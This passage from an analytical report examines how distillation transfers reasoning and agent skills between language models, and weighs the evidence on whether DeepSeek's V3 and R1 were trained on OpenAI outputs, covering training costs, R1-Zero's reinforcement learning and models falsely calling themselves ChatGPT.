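Correct final answers in the training data matter less than one might expect. Only 53.6 percent of the answers in the *s1* training set were right. In the *OpenThoughts* experiments, no method of removing doubtful answers clearly beat keeping them all. For mathematics, checking answers with a GPT model gave an overall average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for discarding half at random. A wrong answer to a hard problem can follow many sound steps, and strict filtering tends to remove the hardest problems.

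The quality of the reasoning has a larger effect. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades by how well they explained and checked each step. Models trained on the top grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the bottom grade. Training on many poor examples can also lower a model's score. When the researchers trained the same model on 100,000 solutions from a widely used mathematics collection, its score dropped to 6.5 percent.

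A weaker model can also be a better teacher. In the *OpenThoughts* comparisons, a student trained on answers from QwQ-32B did better than one trained on answers from R1, although R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on several of the tests, in one case by 23 points. A likely reason is that the smaller model's reasoning was easier to learn from. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies the same idea to a teacher available only through an API. The developer collects several answers to each question and trains the student on the one to which it already assigns the highest probability. This raised scores by an average of 4 points over the baseline.

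Reinforcement learning after imitation can raise scores further, though in the two cases below it added less than imitation had. DeepSeek left this stage out, and said that including it could substantially improve its students. Two other groups continued training the 7-billion-parameter R1 student with reinforcement learning, producing AceReason and Skywork-OR1. In the *OpenThoughts* tests, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 15 on AIME, the R1 student 51.3, AceReason 71.0 and Skywork-OR1 68.3.

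The order of the stages may matter for small models. DeepSeek reported that in early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning from scratch did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME, and the models became repetitive as their answers got longer. Imitation gives a small model a usable way of reasoning, which reinforcement learning can then refine.

### Copying agents when the reasoning is hidden

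Most of these students learned from complete reasoning traces, which leading American companies no longer return. The ability that matters commercially has also shifted from solving exam problems to carrying out long tasks with tools. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tested both changes together. Its teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose API hides the reasoning but returns short summaries of it.

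The researchers tested models on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates everyday apps on a user's behalf, and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in software projects. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters that could already reason well about single questions but did badly on long tasks.

The researchers turned each step of the teacher's work into a training example with an empty space where the reasoning would normally go, followed by the teacher's action. In a second version, they put OpenAI's summary between the empty space and the action. They penalised the student for changing its behaviour on unrelated prompts. During the tests, the student filled the space with its own reasoning.

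| Student and benchmark | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AppWorld | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | 89.3 |
| 32B, AppWorld | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | 89.3 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | 88.2 |
| 32B, SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 |

With summaries, the larger student closed 61 percent of the gap with the teacher on AppWorld and 36 percent on SWE-bench. The training sets were small. For AppWorld, the teacher did 90 training tasks three times each, which produced 270 recorded sessions. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept 2,970 successful sessions out of 4,000. None of the SWE-bench training tasks came from the software projects in the test. The SWE-bench figures for the trained students come from single runs, so they are less certain than the AppWorld averages.

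To test whether hiding the reasoning hurt the student, Kopiczko and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, whose traces they could read. Students trained on actions and summaries did at least as well as students trained on full traces in all four settings. On AppWorld, for example, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 34.5 with summaries and 29.2 with full traces. Only one of the four differences was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that summaries worked about as well as full traces.

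Withholding the summaries as well would not restore much protection. The student scored 17.9 when trained on the teacher's actions alone, and 29.0 when trained with explanations of those actions written afterwards by a model that had not seen the teacher's reasoning. These explanations recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of real summaries, and a copier can produce them without the provider's help.

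*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that the reasoning trace had a larger effect. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a student trained with its teacher's complete visible reasoning succeeded 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.6 percent for one trained with the reasoning removed. Cutting each piece of reasoning short was worse than removing it, with scores of 31.0 and 26.8 percent depending on the length, apparently because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

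*CoT-Proxy* found something similar. The small student scored 33.9 on AppWorld when the researchers put OpenAI's summaries inside the space for reasoning, and 48.2 when they put them after it. Partial reasoning appears to be useful as an explanation of an action but a poor example of how to think. Hiding traces therefore defeats the simplest form of copying but leaves better-designed forms largely intact, at least for tasks like these.

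Simple imitation of agents still has the weakness that Gudibande and colleagues described. *From Proprietary to Open-Source* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, reports that copying the free-form transcripts of closed models leads to drifting style and invented facts. Its method, which converts the teacher's work into a structured format and adds reinforcement learning, brought gains with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as teachers.

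A copier can sometimes get this kind of data without an account. *TraceForge* (2026) takes its 5,000 training examples from a public collection of coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The students that made the gains above started out very weak at the task. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trained stronger students, using the teacher's probabilities to score the students' own attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair, one student rose from 35.9 percent to 39.4 and another from 35.8 to 39.7. These gains of about 4 points are modest compared with those in the table, and they required open teachers whose probabilities the researchers could read. A rival close to the frontier is more like these students than like a 4-billion-parameter model that fails nearly every task.

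### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A common reassurance is that a company that copies another's model can never overtake it. Gudibande and colleagues make a milder claim, that imitation models are "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. The results of the experiments above are consistent with this. The *s1* model finished just behind Gemini on AIME, DeepSeek's best student was 7 points behind R1, and the *CoT-Proxy* students were far behind GPT-5.6 Luna.

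Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the question more systematically. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted ordinary text. Their measure was the cross-entropy, the same negative log-likelihood loss as in fine-tuning, averaged over text that the model had not seen. They found that a student's loss $L_S$ depends on three quantities:

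$$L_S \approx f(N_S, D_S, L_T)$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and $L_T$ is the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through $L_T$.

Some students in these experiments predicted text better than their teachers did, which counts against any general rule that a student cannot surpass its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also found a capacity gap, in which improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it. Their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during the first stage of training, so the numbers do not apply to a customer who fine-tunes a finished model on text.

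A student can do better than the answers it learned from. Suppose a teacher gets a problem right 60 percent of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. A student that learned these probabilities perfectly and always gave its most probable answer would be right every time. Real models benefit from the same effect. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, taking the most common answer from many attempts raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 percent to 86.7. A copier can do this before training by asking the teacher each question several times and keeping the most common answer.

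Reinforcement learning also makes the teacher's ability less of a limit on the student, since rewards come from checking the student's own attempts and do not depend on what the teacher can do. AceReason gained almost 20 points on AIME this way. It remained below R1, but it has about one-hundredth as many parameters. None of these experiments tested the most relevant case, in which a student as large as its teacher first imitates it and then continues with reinforcement learning.

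The ceiling would be limited comfort to a provider even if it held, because a rival that gets most of the way to the teacher has still gained a great deal and can use its own research for the rest. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation cannot produce a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. But when a teacher is already available and those resources are limited, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training would with the same resources. These results suggest that copying mainly saves a rival time and computing power, and that the amount of leakage depends on how short the rival is of either.

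### Whether examples only bring out existing ability

Fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples can make an ordinary model strong at mathematics, and one explanation is that the model already had the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had been exposed to large amounts of reasoning in its first stage of training and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Ye and colleagues propose a formal hypothesis that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples demonstrate its use. If they are right, a company that trains on a rival's answers is largely unlocking ability that its own model already had.

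The *s1* and *LIMO* results support this for competition mathematics. Half an hour of training on a thousand problems, nearly half of them with wrong answers, cannot have taught the student much mathematics. Training on fifty-nine times as much data gave almost no further improvement. The older Qwen model's failure after training on the same examples is also consistent with this, because it had less mathematics to draw on.

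Smaller models do not fit this pattern so well. Over four generations of data from the *OpenThoughts* project and its predecessor, a 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 14.3 to 29.3, 60.7 and then 69.0, as the training set grew from about 17,000 examples to 1.2 million. The choice of questions and the teacher also changed, so dataset size does not explain the whole increase. But scores also rose steadily with dataset size in controlled runs of 316 to 31,600 examples, which suggests that this student needed many examples to do well.

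DeepSeek's comparison also fits poorly with the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning is another way to bring out ability that a base model already has, and after more than 10,000 steps of it, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0 on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6 after training on R1's answers. Either those answers taught the model something new, or they brought out its existing ability much better than a large and expensive reinforcement learning run did.

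Factual knowledge is the clearest exception. A model cannot recall something it never learned, and Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a student on facts beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess. Long tasks with tools are an intermediate case. Kopiczko and colleagues think their students could already reason and mainly needed to learn how to act, which would explain why training on 270 sessions helped so much. Yet the same students remained far behind the teacher at repairing software, even after training on nearly 3,000 sessions.

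So elicitation probably accounts for much of the gain when a strong base model learns to solve exam-style problems, and for less of it when the student is small or the task is long. Gains from elicitation may still harm the provider, and they count as leakage if the rival would not have made them by then without access. Dormant ability is of little use until someone finds the examples that bring it out, and if a thousand are enough, a copier can collect them without generating unusual traffic.

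By February 2025, a developer could get this improvement without buying anything from OpenAI. Ye and colleagues built their 817 examples from human solutions and models with open weights. In the autumn of 2024, when the suspicious activity on OpenAI's API took place, R1 was not yet publicly available as a source of worked reasoning, and o1 did not show its reasoning.

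## What DeepSeek's account of its training supports

If DeepSeek's published account is accurate, R1 got most of its mathematical ability from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which requires no text from OpenAI. OpenAI's outputs could have contributed more to R1's programming ability and to the way it converses. DeepSeek has not released the training data that would show whether they did, and its denials cover only part of that data.

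DeepSeek's account of its training comes from three documents. DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024 and the first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper in January 2025. *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025 after peer review, with a long supplement on data and methods.

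### The base model and the $5.6 million figure

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, produced V3's base model from 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. It took just under two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek measured the work in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, a rate it later used for R1 as well.

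| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

V3's three rows total $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors in January 2025. R1's rows total $294,000, the extra cost of turning an existing base model into a reasoning model.

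Outsiders can roughly check the GPU hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. That implies about 3.3 trillion trillion operations in total, or 340 trillion per second per chip over the reported GPU hours. This is about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large training run, so the reported hours are plausible.

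But the figure is far less than the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation is a trial run that tests the effect of one change). Because the figure is GPU hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries, data licences and any payments to other companies for API access. It probably also excludes the cost of the reasoning model that wrote some of V3's fine-tuning examples. R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many GPU hours as all of V3's training after the base model was complete.

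DeepSeek's low training cost is weak evidence of copying, though it was one of the main reasons people suspected it. About 96 percent of the $5.576 million went on pre-training, and purchased answers could not have replaced much of the pre-training data. Buying 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens at o1's January 2025 output price would have cost almost $9 million. Copying could have saved DeepSeek money on research and paying people to write examples, but the $5.576 million includes neither expense.

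### Where V3's fine-tuning examples came from

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. For mathematics, programming and logic, it started with answers from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but too long and badly formatted. It then trained a specialist model for each subject on two versions of every example. One paired the problem with what DeepSeek calls the "original response", and the other paired it with R1's response and an instruction to reflect and check the work. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, each specialist could combine R1's accuracy with a more concise style. DeepSeek used the specialists' best answers to fine-tune V3.

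V3 therefore learned from an early R1, although DeepSeek released V3 first. Both come from the same base model. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from that base, used the reasoning model's answers to improve V3, and later reused some of V3's fine-tuning data to train the R1 it released.

For writing, role-play and simple questions, an earlier DeepSeek model called V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

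This description has two gaps that leave room for OpenAI's text in V3's training data, though neither is evidence that it was there. DeepSeek does not identify who or what wrote the "original responses". It says the general examples came from V2.5, and if V2.5's own training included ChatGPT's answers, V3 could have inherited some of ChatGPT's habits without DeepSeek buying anything new.

### R1-Zero and its score curve

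The strongest evidence against copying is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write a group of $G$ answers to each problem. A program then gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

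$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at each step. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the method needs a base model that sometimes solves the problems by itself.

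DeepSeek used mathematics problems with a definite result, programming problems with tests, and multiple-choice science and logic questions. The Nature supplement lists about 80,000 of these problems and questions. The mathematics problems came from competitions held before 2023, so their answers did not have to come from another model. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its working in a marked section before the answer, but did not grade the working itself.

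The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent during training. The September 2024 version of o1 scored 74.4 percent. The Nature version of the paper gives R1-Zero's score as 77.9 percent. On the hardest of five levels in another set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55 percent to 90 percent.

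The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. If the base model had already absorbed another model's habit of stopping to reconsider, the word would probably have appeared earlier. But reinforcement learning can amplify a habit that was already present but rare.

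The improvement curve comes entirely from DeepSeek's own records. However, DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can test the finished model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed languages within an answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

R1's training began with a "cold start", a round of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek's two descriptions of these examples differ. In January it wrote that it had explored several ways of getting them, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but it did not name the models. It also mentioned using R1-Zero's outputs and having human annotators refine the results.

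The Nature supplement describes a single procedure. R1-Zero produced several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the ones that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model used those as a pattern for rewriting others. People then checked the output again. DeepSeek names V3 as the model that polished the reasoning and the summaries. It does not say what happened to any examples from the unnamed models it had mentioned in January.

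After a round of reinforcement learning, the developing R1 wrote solutions to a much larger set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 examples with correct answers. Some of these problems were too open for a simple program to mark, so V3 compared the answers with reference solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from V3's fine-tuning data. It fine-tuned the V3 base model again on the combined set, then finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. (It also used these 800,000 examples to train the small student models described earlier.)

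Comparing R1-Zero with R1 shows which abilities depended on these later stages. The scores below come from the supplement, except for o1's, which DeepSeek took from OpenAI's published results because it had difficulty accessing the o1 API from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
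| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 32.9 | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 759 | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions (%) | 84.3 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (% preferred) | 51.1 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

R1-Zero was already close to o1 in mathematics and level with it in science. The later training stages improved performance in mathematics only a little and slightly lowered it in science, but they made R1 far better at general requests and considerably better at programming.

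Part of the programming gain came from the cold start. R1-Zero solved 58.8 percent of medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems. The V3 base model solved 73.3 percent after the cold start alone and 81.8 percent after subsequent reinforcement learning. The few thousand cold-start examples had a large effect, so their origin matters, especially since other researchers have produced large gains in mathematics with only about a thousand examples.

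### What DeepSeek admitted and denied

The January paper had no section on the sources of V3's web data. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek wrote that the base model's training data consisted "exclusively" of plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated for use in training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model might have indirectly acquired knowledge from other powerful models as a result.

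DeepSeek also wrote that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training. In this phase, developers make smaller adjustments to the model and often save their best data for it. DeepSeek said all its cooldown data came from ordinary web crawling.

The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, collects DeepSeek's disclosures. In one of them, DeepSeek says it obtained proprietary datasets under contract from outside suppliers. The statement concerns DeepSeek's data in general, so it does not necessarily contradict the supplement's account of V3. But OpenAI's answers can also reach a developer through bought datasets, perhaps without the developer knowing.

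In DeepSeek's most direct denial, its researchers told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report. They again acknowledged that the base model had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

That denial covers reasoning examples, but not the 200,000 general examples in R1's fine-tuning data or the examples of writing and simple conversation that DeepSeek used for V3. For those, readers have only DeepSeek's statement that they came from its own models and annotators.

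Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the paper's reviewers, told Nature that he could not completely rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought it probably did not need them, because other laboratories' replication attempts suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", though publications of this kind rarely let readers inspect the training data.

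In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used and added technical details. But *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticizes DeepSeek's paper for describing the training data in a single sentence of its main text, and Scientific American noted that DeepSeek had not published the data. The referees could judge whether the explanation was coherent, but they could not search the training examples for text written by OpenAI's models.

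### The claim that the R1 paper describes external data

Some of DeepSeek's accusers have cited its own paper as evidence of copying. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he told a US House committee that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used "external data" to improve R1. He said this immediately after saying that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, so listeners would have taken "external data" to mean data from American models.

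Mahmood's source does not support that reading. DeepSeek used plenty of external data in the ordinary sense, including web pages, competition problems and software faults from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The closest passage to his claim is the January sentence about prompting unnamed models for cold-start examples, which could mean an American model or DeepSeek's own V3 or V2.5.

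Mahmood cited the same paper for a second claim, that DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples". He may have inferred this from the "thousands" of cold-start examples the paper mentions. But DeepSeek describes those examples as rewritten R1-Zero outputs, and the paper doesn't mention OpenAI accounts. A few thousand samples would also be far less than the large amount of data that Bloomberg's sources said had left OpenAI's service. The accusation may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

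### Three explanations compared

There are three main ways in which OpenAI's text might have got into DeepSeek's models, and more than one could have happened.

| Explanation | Route into the model | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination only | Web pages that DeepSeek gathered for pre-training | Signs of ChatGPT's writing, but no dependence on API accounts |
| Deliberate use of GPT-4-class answers | Fine-tuning examples for V3, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1 | Heavy API use before V3's release, with gains mostly in conversation and writing |
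| Copying of o1's reasoning | R1's cold-start examples or its later fine-tuning data | Poor reasoning until the model trains on the copied examples |

DeepSeek admits that V3's web training data was contaminated with answers from OpenAI's models, which would help explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek gives V3's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released a preview of o1. If that date is right, the web data contained answers from GPT-4 and related models but none from o1.

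Contamination cannot explain the reported bulk collection through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Gathering web pages requires no API account, and the collection took place after the cutoff. If contamination was the only way OpenAI's outputs entered DeepSeek's training data, either the accounts were not DeepSeek's or DeepSeek used the replies for something other than training.

One such use is testing. DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o in its December 2024 report, and the Nature supplement describes further tests that needed OpenAI's models. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers in two benchmarks, GPT-4o labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o attempted each of 30 AIME problems 64 times, producing 1,920 answers. Some of this testing took place in 2025, after the activity Microsoft saw. But any AI developer would produce some traffic of this kind, and outsiders cannot tell whether testing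 explains the suspicious requests without knowing their volume and content.

It is hard to estimate how much contamination helped R1. R1-Zero could only learn from problems that the base model sometimes solved, so contamination could have mattered even though the base model scored only 15.6 percent on AIME before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek wrote that the mathematics and code in the web data had exposed the model to many worked solutions, and that this helped it generate plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select. Some of those solutions may have come from ChatGPT.

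To measure how much, if at all, AI-generated pages affected DeepSeek's base model, someone would have to train a second one on the same data with those pages removed. DeepSeek filtered benchmark questions out of its data, removing about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it describes no similar filter for OpenAI's answers. Other companies were crawling the same web, so contamination does little to explain why R1 outperformed their models.

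**Fine-tuning on GPT-4-class answers** fits the reported timing best, because the suspicious collection came shortly before V3's release. Customers could see GPT-4o's whole answer, so there was no hidden reasoning to recover. The likely benefit is the saving on human feedback that Ritwik Gupta described. The gaps in DeepSeek's account also concern fine-tuning, since DeepSeek does not explain the "original responses" or the origins of V2.5's training data.

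DeepSeek says that V2.5 and human annotators produced the general examples in V3's fine-tuning set, which is evidence against the use of GPT-4o's answers. DeepSeek also had its own capable model for this work, so it did not obviously need OpenAI's. No published document shows that the set contains GPT-4o's answers, although DeepSeek's denial to the referees did not rule this out.

Even if DeepSeek did use GPT-4o's answers, they could not account for R1's reasoning. GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on AIME, compared with 39.2 for V3 and 77.9 for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek could not have reached those higher scores by imitating GPT-4o's solutions. The answers would have been more useful for conversation and format, where R1-Zero was very weak and R1 is strong. General examples made up 22 percent of R1's large fine-tuning set, but only about 6 percent of its tokens, because the reasoning examples were much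 longer.

The AlpacaEval scores need some caution because GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and may have rated answers written in a familiar style more highly. A model that had learned to write like ChatGPT could then have scored better without becoming more useful to people.

DeepSeek would have had enough time to copy o1's reasoning, as R1 came out four months after o1-preview. Reinforcement learning took about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, so DeepSeek could have collected examples in the autumn and trained on them before January. It would have had somewhat less than the full four months, because V3's report shows that an internal R1 was already working by December.

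The main obstacle to copying o1 is that it hid its reasoning, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted, so a buyer would not have received the thousands of tokens of trial and error that R1 learned to produce. The buyer could have used another model to reconstruct the missing steps, which worked fairly well in the later experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues. Hiding the reasoning therefore made copying harder and less valuable, but not impossible.

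R1-Zero is a more serious problem for this explanation. If R1's ability came from copied reasoning, a model trained without it should have done poorly. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning examples, yet it scored almost as high as R1 on AIME. It also mixed languages and presented its answers awkwardly, as one would expect from a model rewarded only for correct answers but not from one trained on o1's polished prose.

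As another check, described in the Nature supplement, DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1's release. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in a model that cannot have been trained on o1's outputs. It does not rule out earlier contamination from GPT-4, and 22 percent is far below R1's score.

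It is unclear from DeepSeek's wording whether the company ran this experiment before o1's launch or ran it later on a model from before the launch. An experiment before the launch would be much stronger evidence of independent development, because it would show that DeepSeek was already working on the method when o1 appeared.

Tunstall's remark about replication is the best outside evidence on this point. He told Nature, in a report that Scientific American reprinted, that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning", and he thought the evidence for this was fairly clear. The article does not name the laboratories that did the replications or give their scores. Successful replications show that the recipe works, which makes it unnecessary to assume that DeepSeek copied o1, but they cannot show that DeepSeek used only that recipe.

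OpenAI may also have helped DeepSeek in a way that no data audit would find, by showing that models could improve by reasoning at greater length. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* credited o1 as the first model to do this, and knowing that it worked could have encouraged DeepSeek to invest in the approach sooner. But OpenAI made this public when it announced o1, so restricting API access would not have withheld it.

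### How much of R1's strength each explanation allows

DeepSeek already had a model with R1-Zero's scores, so any fine-tuning examples copied from OpenAI can have added at most the difference between R1-Zero's scores and R1's. Their actual contribution would be smaller, because the later stages also included more reinforcement learning and DeepSeek's own examples.

In mathematics, R1's lead over R1-Zero on AIME is 1.9 points using the Nature score for R1-Zero and 8.8 points using the January score. R1 has no lead in science. Copied reasoning could have mattered in programming, where it could explain at most about 16 points on LiveCodeBench and 585 rating points on Codeforces. DeepSeek attributes part of that gain to the cold-start examples, but outsiders cannot confirm where those examples came from.

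For general conversation, the limit is too wide to rule out much. R1 scored 63 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, and answers from GPT-4-class models could in principle have supplied much of that gain, either directly or through V3's data. DeepSeek did not need o1 for most of it, because V3 had already scored 70.0. Contamination has no similar limit, because it affected the base model from which R1-Zero started.

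All these estimates assume that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as it described. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they cannot inspect the pre-training data, the 1.5 million examples for V3, the cold-start set, the 800,000 examples for R1, the training logs or any invoices for API use. A secret round of fine-tuning before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would invalidate the estimates, and nothing DeepSeek has published can rule that out.

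An outsider could test the most important claim by repeating the experiment. DeepSeek has released the V3 base model and described the algorithm, and the original R1-Zero run cost about $202,000 in computing time at DeepSeek's assumed rate. They would need to assemble a similar set of problems, and the result would not match exactly. But if the same base model again reached about 70 percent on AIME without worked examples, there would be little reason to suspect that R1-Zero's reasoning came from o1.

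## What a model's own writing shows about its training data

DeepSeek keeps its training data private, so outsiders have tried to infer from its public models' writing whose answers the models learned from. There is fairly good evidence that V3 and R1 resemble OpenAI's models, but it reveals little about how the resemblance arose, because accidental contamination of the training data and deliberate copying would both produce it.

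### V3's claim to be ChatGPT

Soon after V3's release, it sometimes answered the question "What model are you?" by saying that it was ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture. In a post on 27 December 2024, quoted by Neowin, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that V3 had claimed to be ChatGPT in 5 of 8 replies and DeepSeek-V3 in the other 3. With only eight replies, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 25 to 90 percent. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a much later model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of fresh conversations.

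Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried harder to make models misidentify themselves. They started with 50 prompts, used an automated tool to make them more effective, and had another model judge the replies. V3 falsely identified itself as another known model or developer in 25 percent of attempts, and R1 in 29 percent. But some of the prompts invited role-play or named other AI systems. When the researchers counted only replies that brought up another identity without a cue in the prompt, the rates fell to 7 percent for V3 and 5 percent for R1.

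Models from many other companies make the same mistake. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found it in 7 of 27 models, and cites an earlier case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, questioned in Chinese, claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. They named OpenAI most often, and models from the American developers Ai2 and Arcee were among those that did. Leading questions make the mistake more likely. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it when asked which version of Claude it was.

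Li and colleagues attributed these false identity claims to hallucination, because the models' outputs had different statistical patterns from those of the models they named. That rules out a company secretly reselling ChatGPT under its own name, but not a company training its model on ChatGPT's answers, since a model trained this way also develops its own patterns.

Contamination explains the habit well. A model can learn its own name only from its training text or from instructions that the developer adds to each conversation. Without those instructions, even the newest models give the right family, such as Claude, but not the right version, according to *LLMs don’t know who they are* (Variengien, 2026). A base model that picks up ChatGPT's name from the web will tend to repeat it until later training teaches it another. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter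 Qwen2.5, whose base model misidentified itself in 20.8 percent of attempts and whose instruction-following version did so in 0.1 percent. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the rates were 28.8 and 8.2 percent. V3 may therefore misidentify itself mainly because DeepSeek spent little effort on teaching it its name.

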